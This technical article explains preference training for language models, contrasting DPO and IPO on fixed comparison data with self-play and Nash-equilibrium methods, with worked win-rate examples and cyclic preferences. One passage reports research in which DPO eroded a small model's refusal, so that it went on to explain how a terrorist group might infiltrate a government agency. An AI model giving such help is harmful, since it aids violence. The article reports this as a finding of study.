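# Preference training against a fixed opponent and against self-generated opponents

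## Preference data, opponents and the game between them

Preference training is a late stage in building a language model. Developers take a model that already writes fluent text, collect pairs of answers to the same question, and have people or another model choose the better answer in each pair. They then adjust the model so that it gives answers like the preferred ones more often. Comparisons suit this purpose because people give consistent comparisons much more easily than consistent scores, as Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) found in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*.

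Preference training compares answers, so every method needs an opponent, meaning a source of answers for the trained model's answers to compete with. Some methods use a fixed set of answer pairs, and the model learns to beat whatever wrote them. Others draw new answers from the model as it trains, and it learns to beat its own answers. Changing the opponent can change which answer counts as best, or it can change only how much can be learned about the best answer from the training data.

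### Prompts, answers and win rates

A prompt x is the text a user supplies, and an answer y is the text the model returns. A policy π is the model treated as a probability distribution over answers, where π(y | x) is the probability of answer y given prompt x. The formulas below omit x because they apply to each prompt separately.

*Direct Language Model Alignment from Online AI Feedback* (Guo, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) illustrates a comparison with a user who asks what to visit in Paris. One answer recommends the cathedral of Notre-Dame, and the other advises the user to avoid Paris and plan a trip to the countryside. If the annotator prefers the first answer, the labelled pair consists of the prompt, the winning answer y⁺ and the losing answer y⁻.

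Different raters can prefer different answers. The preference function p(y ≻ y') is the probability that a rater judges y better than y'. In *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences*, Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2024) attribute the randomness to the choice of rater, so a single label is something like one toss of a biased coin. The probabilities of the two possible preferences sum to one, p(y ≻ y') + p(y' ≻ y) = 1, so an answer compared with itself has a preference probability of one half.

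The win rate extends this from answers to policies. Draw one answer from each policy, look up the preference, and average over many draws:

p(π ≻ π') = average of p(y ≻ y') over y drawn from π and y' drawn from π'.

Suppose 90% of raters prefer the cathedral to the countryside. Policy π recommends the cathedral 80% of the time and the countryside otherwise, while a rival recommends each half the time. Across the four possible pairings, π's win rate is 62%. If the rival is the policy or mix of policies that produced the answers in a fixed data set, it is usually called the data policy, μ.

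### A fixed rival and a moving one

Developers rarely maximise the win rate alone. They add a cost for moving away from a reference policy π_ref, normally the model as it stood before preference training. The cost is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, or KL:

KL(π, π_ref) = average of log[π(y) / π_ref(y)] over y drawn from π.

The penalty is zero when the two policies agree and grows as π puts more probability on answers that π_ref seldom gives. Its strength is set by τ. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) give the standard reasons for the penalty in *Direct Preference Optimization*. It keeps the model among answers on which the learned measure of quality is accurate, and stops the model from collapsing onto a single high-scoring answer.

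With a fixed opponent, the objective that Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues propose is

maximise over π: p(π ≻ μ) − τ KL(π, π_ref).

If the even split in the Paris example serves as both μ and π_ref, the policy that recommends the cathedral 80% of the time has a KL of about 0.19. At τ = 0.1 its objective comes to 0.62 − 0.02, or about 0.60. The two parts are distinct even when one model fills both. As μ it is the rival to beat, and as π_ref it is the anchor. (The literature's notation does not help here, since some papers write μ for the reference policy.)

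Because μ never changes, each answer y has a constant value, p(y ≻ μ), and training is an ordinary maximisation problem. DPO and IPO, the practical methods for fixed data, turn such problems into losses computed directly on the labelled pairs.

The second objective lets the rival be a policy too. Calandriello, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Human Alignment of Large Language Models through Online Preference Optimisation*, write the payoff to a player who chooses π against a rival's π' as

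p(π ≻ π') − τ KL(π, π_ref) + τ KL(π', π_ref).

The rival's payoff is the same expression with π and π' exchanged, so the game is symmetric, and the payoffs always sum to one. If π' is fixed at μ, the last term is constant and the objective reduces to the fixed-opponent one. The two objectives therefore differ only in whether the rival can respond. If it can, an answer's score, p(y ≻ π'), changes whenever the rival does. In self-play, the rival is the current policy or a recent copy of it, so training itself changes the scores.

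Swamy, Dann and colleagues (2024) proved in *A Minimaximalist Approach to Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that self-play needs only one model in memory. Two players who start from the same policy and follow the same update rule in a symmetric game stay identical at every step, so the second player is redundant.

### Equilibrium and distance from it

The fixed-opponent objective asks for a policy that does well against μ. The game calls for a policy that no rival can beat. With the penalty set aside, a Nash equilibrium is a policy π* for which

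p(π* ≻ π') ≥ 1/2 for every policy π'.

If policies can randomise, von Neumann's minimax theorem guarantees at least one equilibrium, though there may be many. Munos, Valko and colleagues (2024) prove in *Nash Learning from Human Feedback* that there is exactly one when the payoffs include the KL penalty. But this is the equilibrium of the penalised game, and a policy not subject to the penalty may still beat the equilibrium policy more than half the time.

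Exploitability measures how far a policy falls short:

exploitability(π) = max over π' of p(π' ≻ π) − 1/2.

*Unregularized Linear Convergence in Zero-Sum Game from Preference Feedback* (Chen, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) measures policies by the duality gap, which is twice this margin. In the Paris example, the strongest rival always recommends the cathedral and beats the 80% policy 58% of the time, which gives the 80% policy an exploitability of 0.08 and a duality gap of 0.16. The same 80% policy beats the even split 62% of the time, so a policy with a good win rate against one opponent can still lose to another.

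Training produces a sequence of policies π₁, π₂, …, π_T. The last iterate is π_T, the model at the end of the run. The average iterate is the mixture (π₁ + … + π_T)/T, which amounts to picking one of the saved models at random for each prompt. Many guarantees for games cover only the average, and the policies themselves may keep circling the equilibrium. Chen and colleagues object that deploying the average requires storing and running all those models. Swamy and colleagues point out that the mixture is, in theory, itself a single policy. Representing the mixture as one neural network is harder, because averaging the weights of several networks does not generally average their output probabilities. One of the algorithms that Munos and colleagues tested averages the weights anyway, as an approximation.

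### One score per answer, or a cycle

Much of the field assumes that preferences come from scores. Under the Bradley-Terry model each answer has a single score r(y), and

p(y ≻ y') = σ(r(y) − r(y')), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)).

Chess ratings work on the same principle. A score difference of about 2.2 gives the 90% preference for the cathedral. A reward model is a network that learns r from labelled pairs. The term "preference model" is broader and also covers models that take both answers as input and predict p(y ≻ y') without scoring each answer.

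If the assumption holds, the answer with the highest score has the highest win rate against every opponent, because σ always increases with r(y). Changing the opponent can still change the size of the differences in win rate, and therefore how a policy under a KL penalty distributes probability across answers.

A preference cycle, in which raters prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A, breaks the assumption. Scores would have to satisfy r(A) > r(B) > r(C) > r(A), which is impossible. Pooling the votes of three groups of raters can produce a cycle even if each group has a consistent ranking. Psychologists have long disputed whether individuals also have cyclic preferences, but the case for the game does not depend on it. When there is a cycle, the best answer depends on the opponent. Against a rival that mostly writes B the best reply is A, and against one that mostly writes C it is B. The fixed-opponent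 objective does not assume Bradley-Terry, but it still reduces each answer to one number, its win rate against μ, so how it ranks A, B and C depends on how often μ writes each of them.

### Who writes, who labels, and when

Papers tend to sort methods into "offline" and "online", terms that combine three separate choices: who wrote the compared answers, who labels them, and whether the set is refreshed during training. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment*, a survey by Raheja and Pochhi (2026), treats the data source as a separate axis from the preference model and the form of regularisation, but that axis still combines authorship with refreshing. Guo and colleagues separate the two in their comparison of methods, which has one column for whether the current model writes the answers and another for whether the feedback is fresh.

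Labels can come from people, a trained preference model, or a judge, which is a language model instructed to choose between two answers. Guo and colleagues used a large version of Google's PaLM 2 to judge the answers of a much smaller one. Such judges can favour whichever answer comes first, so the researchers scored each pair in both orders and averaged the scores.

The choices are easy to confound. When Guo and colleagues compared online with offline training, the offline runs used human labels on answers from other models, and the online runs used a judge's labels on the current model's fresh answers. Human raters clearly favoured the online models, but all three choices differed between the runs, so the result is good evidence for the combination and weaker evidence for any one choice.

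Christiano and colleagues came closer to isolating the effect of refreshing the comparison data. Their system learned a reward model from comparisons of short video clips of an agent playing Atari games or controlling simulated robots. It normally gathered comparisons throughout training, but a variant that gathered them only at the beginning performed poorly. In Pong, the variant's agent sometimes learned to avoid losing points without learning to score any, which led to endless rallies. In these tests, a program with access to the true reward supplied the labels, so the standard for good play was the same in both versions. The early comparisons hurt performance only because they were uninformative about the situations the agent reached as it improved.

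However, a fixed data set does not require a fixed opponent. *SLiC-HF* (Zhao, Joshi and colleagues, 2023) used 64,000 human comparisons of summaries written by several earlier models in two ways. The first version trained directly on those pairs. The second trained a model on the comparisons to predict human choices, then sampled eight new summaries per document from the starting model and used the predictor to rank them. The second version therefore compared summaries from the model's own starting point, although it relied on the same human data.

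Authorship and labelling are separate factors, as results from Zhao and colleagues show. They measured how often a pairwise ranking model preferred each system's summaries to human-written references. Direct training reached 82.9%. Training on new summaries labelled by a reward model, which scores one summary at a time, reached 82.4%, so changing the author alone brought no gain on this measure. When the pairwise ranking model supplied the labels, the figure rose to 86.2%. The comparison favours this version, because the same ranking model did both the labelling and the grading. Human ratings showed the same ordering, though. Raters preferred the ranking-model version to an earlier reinforcement-learning system 66% of the time, against 56% for the reward-model version. Another weakness of direct training was that its summaries kept getting longer as training went on.

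In that experiment, the new answers came from the starting model and stayed fixed. In standard reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the current policy generates new answers throughout training, and a reward model learned from a fixed set of comparisons scores them, as Song, Swamy and colleagues describe in *The Importance of Online Data*. Munos and colleagues did the same with a pairwise preference model in place of the reward model. They trained some policies against themselves and another against the unchanging starting model.

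| Method | Who writes the answers | Who labels or scores them | Refreshed during training? |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO (Rafailov and colleagues) | A fixed data policy | People | No |
| SLiC-HF, direct (Zhao and colleagues) | Several earlier models | People | No |
| SLiC-HF, sample and rank (Zhao and colleagues) | The starting model | A model trained on human comparisons | No |
| Standard RLHF (Song and colleagues) | The current model | A reward model trained on human comparisons | Answers yes, human labels no |
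| Online AI feedback (Guo and colleagues) | The current model | A language-model judge | Yes |
| Learning from video clips (Christiano and colleagues) | The current agent | People, through a reward model | Yes, including the human labels |

Researchers disagree somewhat about how far to trust a frozen labeller on new answers. Guo and colleagues warn that a reward model trained on one policy's answers gets no correction when it scores another's. Munos and colleagues expect this problem to affect pairwise models less, because the quantity they estimate, the share of people who prefer y to y', does not depend on which policy produced either answer. They concede that with limited data the estimate will still be worse where comparisons are scarce. Even on held-out comparisons from the same collection as its training data, the ranking model of Zhao and colleagues agreed with human choices only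 73% of the time.

### From reward models to games

The approach of Christiano and colleagues, which uses reinforcement learning against a Bradley-Terry reward model, became the standard way to train language models on preferences. In 2023 Rafailov and colleagues introduced DPO, which keeps the Bradley-Terry assumption but trains the policy directly on a fixed set of comparisons, without a separate reward model. IPO followed within months and replaced the score with the win rate against μ. Separately, social choice theorists had studied the game's equilibrium since the 1960s as a way to combine conflicting votes. Researchers on "dueling bandits", problems in which a learner sees only which of two options won, had also adopted this equilibrium, calling it the von Neumann winner. Munos and colleagues brought it to language models as Nash learning from human feedback, in work first circulated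 in 2023. Swamy and colleagues followed with Self-Play Preference Optimization (SPO), in which a single policy makes several attempts at a task and the reward for each attempt is the share of the others it beats.

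## DPO and IPO: training on a fixed set of comparisons

Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) and Identity Preference Optimisation (IPO) train a model on a fixed set of labelled pairs, without generating any text during training. For each pair, both losses use only the probabilities of the winning and losing answers under the model in training and under the reference policy. The two derivations share most of their steps, but IPO uses a win rate as an answer's value, while DPO uses a Bradley-Terry score. This difference matters a great deal when raters agree.

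### From the fixed-opponent objective to the IPO loss

Written out answer by answer, the fixed-opponent objective p(π ≻ μ) − τ KL(π, π_ref) is

sum over y of π(y) × [p(y ≻ μ) − τ log(π(y) / π_ref(y))].

With μ fixed, define a policy

π*(y) = π_ref(y) exp(p(y ≻ μ)/τ) / Z,

where Z is the total that makes the probabilities sum to one. A line of algebra turns the objective into τ log Z − τ KL(π, π*). The first term does not involve π, and the KL is zero only when π equals π*, so π* is the unique best policy. It is the reference policy with each answer weighted up according to its win rate. At τ = 0.1, an answer that beats μ ten percentage points more often than another gains on it by a factor of e, about 2.7.

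For a language model, Z runs over every possible text, so nobody can compute π* directly. But Z cancels when two answers are compared. Let the log-ratio gap be

h(y, y') = log[π(y) / π_ref(y)] − log[π(y') / π_ref(y')],

which measures how far training has moved the odds of y over y' from where the reference policy had them. For the best policy, h(y, y') = [p(y ≻ μ) − p(y' ≻ μ)]/τ.

One could fit h to this value by least squares if the data contained win rates. They contain a winner and a loser for each pair. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues prove that the label is enough. If both answers are independent draws from μ, replacing the difference in win rates with 1 for a win and 0 for a loss changes the average squared loss only by a constant. Each labelled pair then counts twice, with a target of 1/τ in the order winner–loser and a target of 0 in the reverse order. The average of (h − 1/τ)² and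 h² is (h − 1/(2τ))² plus a constant, which gives the IPO loss:

average over labelled pairs of (h(y⁺, y⁻) − 1/(2τ))².

Every pair has the same target, however close the choice was. The strength of a preference affects the fit only through disagreement between raters. If some chose y and others y', their targets are opposite and the fitted value lies between them. *Margin Adaptive DPO* (2025) criticises the uniform target for ignoring how close each choice was, and instead amplifies the training signal on close pairs and damps it on clear ones.

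### From Bradley-Terry scores to the DPO loss

DPO starts from the standard RLHF objective, which has a score r(y) where IPO has a win rate. The same algebra gives a best policy proportional to π_ref(y) exp(r(y)/τ). Rafailov and colleagues solved this for the score:

r(y) = τ log[π(y) / π_ref(y)] + τ log Z.

The Bradley-Terry model uses only differences between scores, so Z drops out again and the predicted preference is p(y ≻ y') = σ(τ h(y, y')). Choosing the policy that makes the observed labels most likely means minimising

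average over labelled pairs of −log σ(τ h(y⁺, y⁻)).

The language model therefore serves as its own reward model. Each update raises the log-probability of the winner and lowers that of the loser, with a weight of σ(−τh), which is large when the model ranks the loser above the winner and shrinks as h grows. Rafailov and colleagues found that without this weight the model's text could degenerate.

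The data policy μ does not appear in the DPO loss formula, but it determines which pairs the loss is averaged over. Whether this affects the final policy depends on the Bradley-Terry assumption. If the assumption holds, the average log-odds of y being preferred to μ's answers equal r(y) minus the average score of those answers. Changing μ shifts this value by the same amount for every y, and normalisation cancels the shift. With enough data and every answer represented, DPO therefore has the same target policy for any μ, and μ affects only how precisely that policy can be estimated from the data.

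If the assumption fails, no set of scores fits every pair, and the best fit is a compromise weighted towards the pairs that μ produces most often. Chen, He and colleagues (2026), in *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment*, stress that this makes the invariance fragile. The assumption can fail even when the preferences form a consistent order. Suppose 60% of raters prefer A to B and 60% prefer B to C. Bradley-Terry then implies that 69% prefer A to C, so if the true figure is 90%, no scores fit. Wills, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Learning Theory for Direct Preference Optimization*, measure the misfit by adding up the log-odds around each triangle of answers. This sum is zero for all triangles exactly when Bradley-Terry holds. They prove that a larger network cannot remove the resulting error.

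IPO depends on μ more explicitly, because its target includes the win rate against μ. Under Bradley-Terry, μ cannot change the ranking of answers. But Chen, He and colleagues find that, under some conditions, when μ produces good answers more often, the gaps between those answers' win rates widen and the trained policy becomes less varied.

### Two answers, worked through

In an example with two answers, y₁ and y₂, both μ and π_ref assign each answer probability 1/2, and τ = 0.1. Raters prefer y₁ 90% of the time.

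For IPO, μ produces y₁ half the time and y₂ the other half, so the win rate of y₁ against μ is 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.7, and the win rate of y₂ is 0.3. The best gap is (0.7 − 0.3)/0.1 = 4. Minimizing the loss gives the same value, because nine labels in ten have a target of 5 and one in ten has a target of −5, for an average of 4. For DPO, the prediction σ(0.1 × h) must equal 0.9, so h = log(9)/0.1, or about 22.

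If y₁ wins every time, the win rates are 0.75 and 0.25 and IPO's gap rises to 5. DPO's prediction would have to equal 1, which σ never reaches. Every increase in the gap therefore lowers DPO's loss, and there is no finite optimum.

| How often y₁ wins | IPO: best gap | IPO: probability left for y₂ | DPO: best gap | DPO: probability left for y₂ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 1 | 27% | 4 | 1.7% |
| 90% | 4 | 1.8% | 22 | about 1 in 3.5 billion |
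| 99% | 4.9 | 0.7% | 46 | about 1 in 10²⁰ |
| 100% | 5 | 0.7% | no finite optimum | 0 in the limit |

Some of the contrast comes from units. IPO weighs τ against a win rate between 0 and 1, while DPO weighs it against a score with no upper limit, so τ = 0.1 is a much weaker penalty in DPO. Raising DPO's τ to about 0.55 would reduce its gap in the 90% case to 4, but no choice of τ helps in the last row. Moving from 90% to 99% agreement also more than doubles DPO's gap, while IPO's changes much less.

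With only two answers, μ doesn't affect IPO's solution, because the gap is (p(y₁ ≻ y₂) − 1/2)/τ for any mix of the two in the data. A fixed opponent can affect the gap only when there is a third answer.

### Certain labels and over-fitting

The last row describes most preference data. A typical data set has one label per pair, so one answer in each pair has won every recorded comparison. Even with three independent raters and a true preference of 80%, all three labels favour the better answer about half the time. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues argue that on such data DPO over-fits the sample and in effect ignores the KL penalty. They trained small policies that chose among three answers for 18,000 steps, using three comparisons that formed a consistent ranking. DPO converged on always giving the top answer at every τ they tried, while IPO stayed near the reference policy when τ was large.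 In a related test, DPO reduced the probability of an answer that never won in the data to zero.

RLHF with a separate reward model had not suffered as visibly from this overfitting. "A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences" attributes the difference to underfitting in the reward model. If one response is always preferred to another, fitting the labels exactly requires an infinite gap between their scores, but in practice a regularised reward network never produces one. DPO has no separate reward network, so it loses this accidental safeguard.

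The outcome is less clear-cut in a real language model, because the model shares its weights across all pairs and conflicting labels on similar pairs limit how far the gap can grow. With few pairs and long training, though, the gap keeps growing. *On the Sparsity of Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) reports a run of DPO on GPT-2 Medium, a small older model, with 100 human-labelled pairs. The average difference in log-probability between winner and loser was 11.7 after one pass over the data, 54.0 after 100 and 128.6 after 1,000. This is not a realistic way to train a product, but it shows that the final gap depends on the number of training steps as well as on τ. Developers usually stop early, which acts as a second, less explicit penalty.

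A statistical argument also favours the squared loss. *Design Considerations in Offline Preference-based RL* (Agarwal, Dann and Marinov, 2025) bounds the distance between the trained policy and the best one that the loss can identify. The bound depends on coverage and tightens as the curvature of the loss increases. The squared loss has constant curvature, while the curvature of the logistic loss falls from 0.25 where the model is undecided to 0.09 where it is 90% sure and less than 0.01 where it is 99.3% sure. For confident predictions, a policy can therefore have a nearly perfect logistic loss and still be far from the optimum. In the paper's test on a summarisation benchmark, IPO's loss did better than DPO's. Dropping the reference policy from the loss made results slightly but consistently worse.

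Because IPO's target is bounded, a low loss does not guarantee a correct ranking. *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* (2024) points out that a model can reach zero IPO loss and still find the losing answer more probable, if the reference policy favoured that answer by more than 1/(2τ) in log-probability. At τ = 0.1 the threshold is 5, which is not much for answers hundreds of words long. This can be seen as the penalty working as intended, since it is meant to keep the policy near the reference.

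### How probability leaves the data

Both losses depend only on the gap h, which is a difference, so halving the probabilities of both the winner and the loser changes neither h nor the loss. The lost probability goes to answers that are not in the data.

Im, Danieli and colleagues (2026), in *Normalized Rewards for Preference Optimization*, illustrate this with a reference policy that gives three answers A, B and C probabilities of 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3. The data contain a single comparison, in which B beat A. Suppose training makes B twice as likely as A. The policy could end at 0.23, 0.47 and 0.30, which is presumably what the developers wanted. It could also end at 0.10, 0.20 and 0.70, where the preferred answer has become less likely and C, which nobody has rated, gets most of the probability. DPO and IPO assign these two policies the same loss. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues prove more generally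 that the IPO loss has infinitely many minimisers if μ never produces some answer that the reference policy can give.

The KL penalty in the original objective would have ruled most of them out, because it covers every answer. The pairwise loss keeps only the penalty's effect on the answers in the data. Pipano, Sabach and colleagues (2026) show in *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences* that the same DPO loss follows from a different objective that penalises changes only to answers in the data. Each of these answers contributes π_ref(y) × t log t to the penalty, where t is its new probability divided by its old one. The sum of this term over all possible answers is never negative, but the term for a single answer can be, and it is lowest at t = 1/e. The truncated penalty is therefore lowest when the answers in the data are cut to about 37% of their former probability.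 If some answer outside the data scores at least as well as those inside it, every optimal policy for this objective cuts the answers in the data to that fraction or lower.

The example above shows that the loss allows probability to move to answers outside the pair, but not why this happens in practice. In a lookup table with one adjustable number per answer, a DPO step on that example would raise B's number, lower A's and leave C's unchanged, so B would gain. In a neural network the two answers share weights, so lowering the loser's probability can also lower the winner's. *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* (2026) cites evidence that this effect, known as likelihood displacement, is related to how similar the model's internal representations of the two answers are. Im and colleagues found the effect concentrated in a few tokens (words or parts of words). In their DPO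 runs on an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, most tokens changed by less than 2.5 units of log-probability, but the largest drop in an answer was typically about 10. Tokens that were improbable to begin with dominate the update, which may explain the concentration.

Measurements of this fall are now common. In the GPT-2 run, the average log-probability of the preferred answers dropped from −247 to −308, while that of the rejected answers dropped from −259 to −437. Both became less likely, but the gap between them widened. *ACPO* (2026), a study of models that take images as well as text, reports that the preferred answers' log-ratio to the reference model rose at first during DPO, then declined markedly after step 1,000.

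*A Zeroth-Order Paradigm* describes an experiment by Razin and colleagues on Gemma-2B-it, a small Google model that at first refused to explain how a terrorist organisation might infiltrate a government agency. After DPO it complied, because the training had moved probability away from refusals.

But a fall in likelihood is sometimes fine. An answer's probability is the probability of its exact wording, and if both answers in a pair are mediocre, a good policy ought to give both less often. Im and colleagues note that DPO often improves the quality of a model's text while making the preferred answers less likely, which makes sense if most of the fall comes from a handful of tokens. It is more useful to check answers outside the pair as well. *Gradient-Gated DPO* (2026) tracks how the probabilities of both preferred and unrelated answers change, to distinguish healthy redistribution from broad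 suppression.

We cannot make that distinction from the loss on the training pairs. Wills and colleagues prove that when the DPO loss is low, the policy has raised the preferred answer's probability relative to the other's on nearly as many pairs as any predictor could get right, but this guarantee only covers pairs like those in the data. Calandriello and colleagues warn that a policy can have a low loss on fixed data and still choose bad answers that are not in the data. Training on the model's own answers would include those answers in the loss.

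### Repairs that keep the data fixed

Im and colleagues add a penalty on any change in the pair's total probability, using length-adjusted probabilities so that long answers do not outweigh short ones. In the three-answer example, the penalty selects the policy that leaves C's probability at 0.30. For the Llama model, they report relative gains of more than 20% on AlpacaEval 2 (a benchmark judged by a language model) and more than 9% on general ability tests.

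Another approach changes the divergence. Pipano and colleagues replace t log t with half the square of log t, which is lowest at t = 1, so the penalty no longer favours pushing down the answers in the data. The resulting method, SquaredPO, reduced displacement when they trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on summaries of Reddit posts, but its performance on standard benchmarks was about the same as DPO's.

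Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Provably Mitigating Corruption, Overoptimization, and Verbosity Simultaneously*, start from pessimism, the principle that an answer should be presumed poor if there is no data on it. They add a term to the DPO loss that favours answers from a baseline policy, which developers can choose to resemble the data. Two further terms allow for wrong labels and discourage long answers. The simplest version of this idea, ordinary supervised training on good answers alongside DPO, has been in use for some time. According to *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm*, Razin and colleagues found that removing pairs whose two answers were too similar could work better than adding supervised training.

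None of these methods can find out whether an unseen answer is good. They keep the policy close to rated answers, which is prudent, but if C in the example were the best of the three, a repair that held it at 0.30 would keep the model from improving.

The choice of loss also affects which policy is optimal, even when the opponent and the data stay the same. *InSPO* (Li, Lan and Qi, 2025) treats this as a defect and proves that the optimum depends on the function applied to the preference probabilities and on the reference policy. A difference between a DPO model and a self-play model may therefore come entirely from the loss rather than the opponent.

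### The case for fixed pairs

Fixed pairs remain popular despite these problems, in large part because training on them takes less computation and memory. A language model writes an answer one token at a time but can compute the probability of an existing answer in a single pass, so training on stored answers avoids the slowest part of reinforcement learning. Developers also don't need to train a reward model or keep one in memory. And because neither the pairs nor the reference policy change, they can compute the reference probabilities once and store them. Rafailov and colleagues found that DPO matched or beat the usual reinforcement-learning method on summaries and single-turn dialogue, in models of up to 6 billion parameters and with little tuning. Im and colleagues note that developers still use such methods successfully in post-training despite the known failures, and cite the reports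 on Meta's Llama 3 and on OLMo, an open research model.

Fixed data also make experiments easier to interpret. Two teams can train on the same pairs and attribute a difference in results to the loss or the settings. When a model generates its own training data, a small change early in the run changes the data it trains on later, and repeating the experiment exactly requires the same judge as well as the same code.

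People can rate a fixed set of comparisons carefully, over weeks if necessary, and others can check the labels, remove errors and reuse the set. People cannot keep up with a model that produces thousands of new answers an hour, so training on fresh answers nearly always relies on a reward model or a judge. With fixed pairs labelled by people, no judge is involved, so the model cannot learn to exploit a judge's mistakes, such as a preference for longer answers, though it can still learn the raters' biases.

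These advantages are greatest when the pairs come from the model being trained. The original DPO recipe samples both answers from the reference policy. For public data sets written by another model, Rafailov and colleagues recommend first fine-tuning the reference policy on the preferred answers, so that it more closely resembles the source of the data. This narrows the mismatch at the start of training, but the policy still moves away from the fixed pairs as it learns.

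## A three-answer example: how the opponent changes the best answer

Suppose a prompt has three possible answers, A, B and C. Raters prefer A to B 80% of the time, B to C 80% of the time, and C to A 90% of the time. Without a KL penalty, the best policy against a fixed data policy μ always gives the answer with the highest win rate against μ.

### One cycle, three data policies

The table gives each answer's win rate against single answers and against three versions of μ. The numbers in brackets are the shares of A, B and C in the data.

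| Answer | Against A | Against B | Against C | μ = (⅓, ⅓, ⅓) | μ = (0.2, 0.6, 0.2) | μ = (0.2, 0.2, 0.6) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50% | 80% | 10% | 46.7% | **60%** | 32% |
| B | 20% | 50% | 80% | 50% | 50% | **62%** |
| C | 90% | 20% | 50% | **53.3%** | 40% | 52% |

Against a uniform μ, the best answer is C because it beats A so often. But B beats C 80% of the time, so a policy that always answers C has an exploitability of 0.3. Against the other two versions of μ, the best answers are A and B respectively. The raters are the same in every column, so the change in the best answer comes from the opponent. More data would not remove this effect because the win rates are already exact.

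The Nash equilibrium is to answer A 30% of the time, B 40% and C 30%. Against this mixture the three answers have win rates of

- A: 0.3 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.5
- B: 0.3 × 0.2 + 0.4 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.5
- C: 0.3 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.2 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.5

Every rival policy is a mixture of A, B and C, so none can win more than half the time. In a three-answer cycle, each answer's share is proportional to the winning margin between the other two. B gets the largest share because C beats A by the widest margin. Self-play is designed to reach this mixture, though some versions cycle around it without converging.

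Pooling the votes of people with consistent rankings could not produce a cycle this strong. Anyone with a consistent ranking agrees with at most two of the statements "A beats B", "B beats C" and "C beats A", so the three percentages can add up to at most 200%. Here they add up to 250%, which requires raters, or a judge, with cyclic preferences. A milder cycle can arise when raters have consistent rankings but disagree with each other. For example, if 30% of raters rank the answers A > B > C, 30% rank them B > C > A, 30% rank them C > A > B, and 10% rank them C > B > A, the three percentages are 60%, 60% and 70%. The win rates against a uniform μ happen to be the same as in the table, so C is again the best answer against μ, although B beats it 60% of the time.

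### The same game with a KL penalty

In practice, a KL penalty keeps the policy from always answering C. With τ = 0.1 and a uniform distribution as both μ and the reference policy, the IPO solution is about (0.23, 0.32, 0.45). The best rival to this policy always answers B and wins 56.5% of the time, so exploitability falls from 0.3 to 0.065.

Most of that improvement comes from staying close to a reference policy that was already hard to exploit. No rival beats the uniform policy more than 53.3% of the time. Training raised the policy's win rate against μ from 50% to 50.7%, but it also raised the best rival's win rate against the policy by about three points. At τ = 0.01, the policy answers C 96% of the time, and the best rival beats it 79% of the time.

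The game with the same penalty, τ = 0.1, has its equilibrium at about (0.28, 0.39, 0.33). A rival without the penalty can beat that policy too, but only 51.4% of the time.

### A case without a cycle

The opponent can matter even when majority preferences form a consistent ranking. *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* (Liu, Long and colleagues, 2025) gives an example with five raters. With the answers relabelled, three raters rank them A, B, C and two rank them B, C, A. A therefore beats each of the others 60% of the time, and B always beats C.

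Against a uniform μ, A has a win rate of 56.7%, B 63.3% and C 30%. The fixed-opponent objective selects B, although A beats both other answers head-to-head. B leads because it always beats C. B's win rate minus A's is 0.5μ(C) − 0.1, where μ(C) is C's share of the data, so B leads exactly when that share is above 20%. Developers could therefore change the objective's choice from A to B by adding copies of C, even though no rater ranks C first.

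The Nash policy always answers A, whatever μ is. Liu and colleagues prove that a game with no ties and no KL penalty has a single-answer equilibrium exactly when one answer beats every other. Social choice theorists call such an answer a Condorcet winner.

A is not obviously the better choice. Every rater puts B first or second, while two of the five put A last. B would win under the Borda count, a voting rule based on average rank. Theorists have argued about Borda and Condorcet for more than two centuries, and a developer could reasonably side with Borda here, but letting the choice depend on how many copies of C happen to be in the data is harder to defend.

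DPO would also favour B. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025) point out in *Distortion of AI Alignment* that IPO, DPO and standard RLHF all select the same answer when there is no penalty. This holds if both answers in each pair are independent draws from μ. The best-fitting Bradley-Terry scores must then reproduce each answer's overall win rate against μ, and an answer's predicted win rate rises with its score. The scores therefore rank the answers by win rate.

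### Why the effect disappears under Bradley-Terry

The proof that μ cannot change the top answer under Bradley-Terry is short. The win rate of an answer y is

p(y ≻ μ) = sum over y' of μ(y') × σ(r(y) − r(y')).

If r(y) > r(z), then σ(r(y) − r(y')) > σ(r(z) − r(y')) for every answer y', because σ is increasing. Averaging over y' with the weights μ(y') preserves the inequality, so p(y ≻ μ) > p(z ≻ μ) for every μ. The answer with the highest score is therefore the best reply to every data policy. It also wins at least half the time against every other answer, so it is a Nash equilibrium.

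The proof uses only one property of σ, that a better answer does better against every rival. This property does not hold in the five-rater example, where A beats B but B does better than A against C.

With a KL penalty, μ can still affect the relative odds of the answers after training. Suppose three answers have scores of 2, 1 and 0, and τ = 0.1. If μ always produces the worst answer, IPO multiplies the odds of the best over the second-best by about 4.5. If μ always produces the best answer, IPO multiplies those odds by about 10.

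### How often preferences are cyclic

There are few good measurements of how often people's preferences form cycles. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), which introduces a family of reward models, calls human preferences "often intransitive" but gives no rate. Its data pipeline corrects or down-weights labels that form cycles. *LFQA-HP-1M* (Jahan, Iqbal and Ray Choudhury, 2026) presents 1.3 million human comparisons of long answers but reports cycle rates only for AI judges.

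Liu and colleagues randomly drew the shares of raters holding each of the six possible rankings of three answers, and about 6% of the draws produced a cycle. They also prove that a cycle somewhere becomes almost certain as the number of answers grows, provided that at least three raters draw their rankings from a model in which no answer is overwhelmingly better than the rest. This theorem describes small panels of raters better than it describes the preferences of a population, because in their model the chance that a single rater prefers one answer to another follows Bradley-Terry exactly. If the answers differ in quality, polling enough raters about any fixed set of answers would make the cycles disappear.

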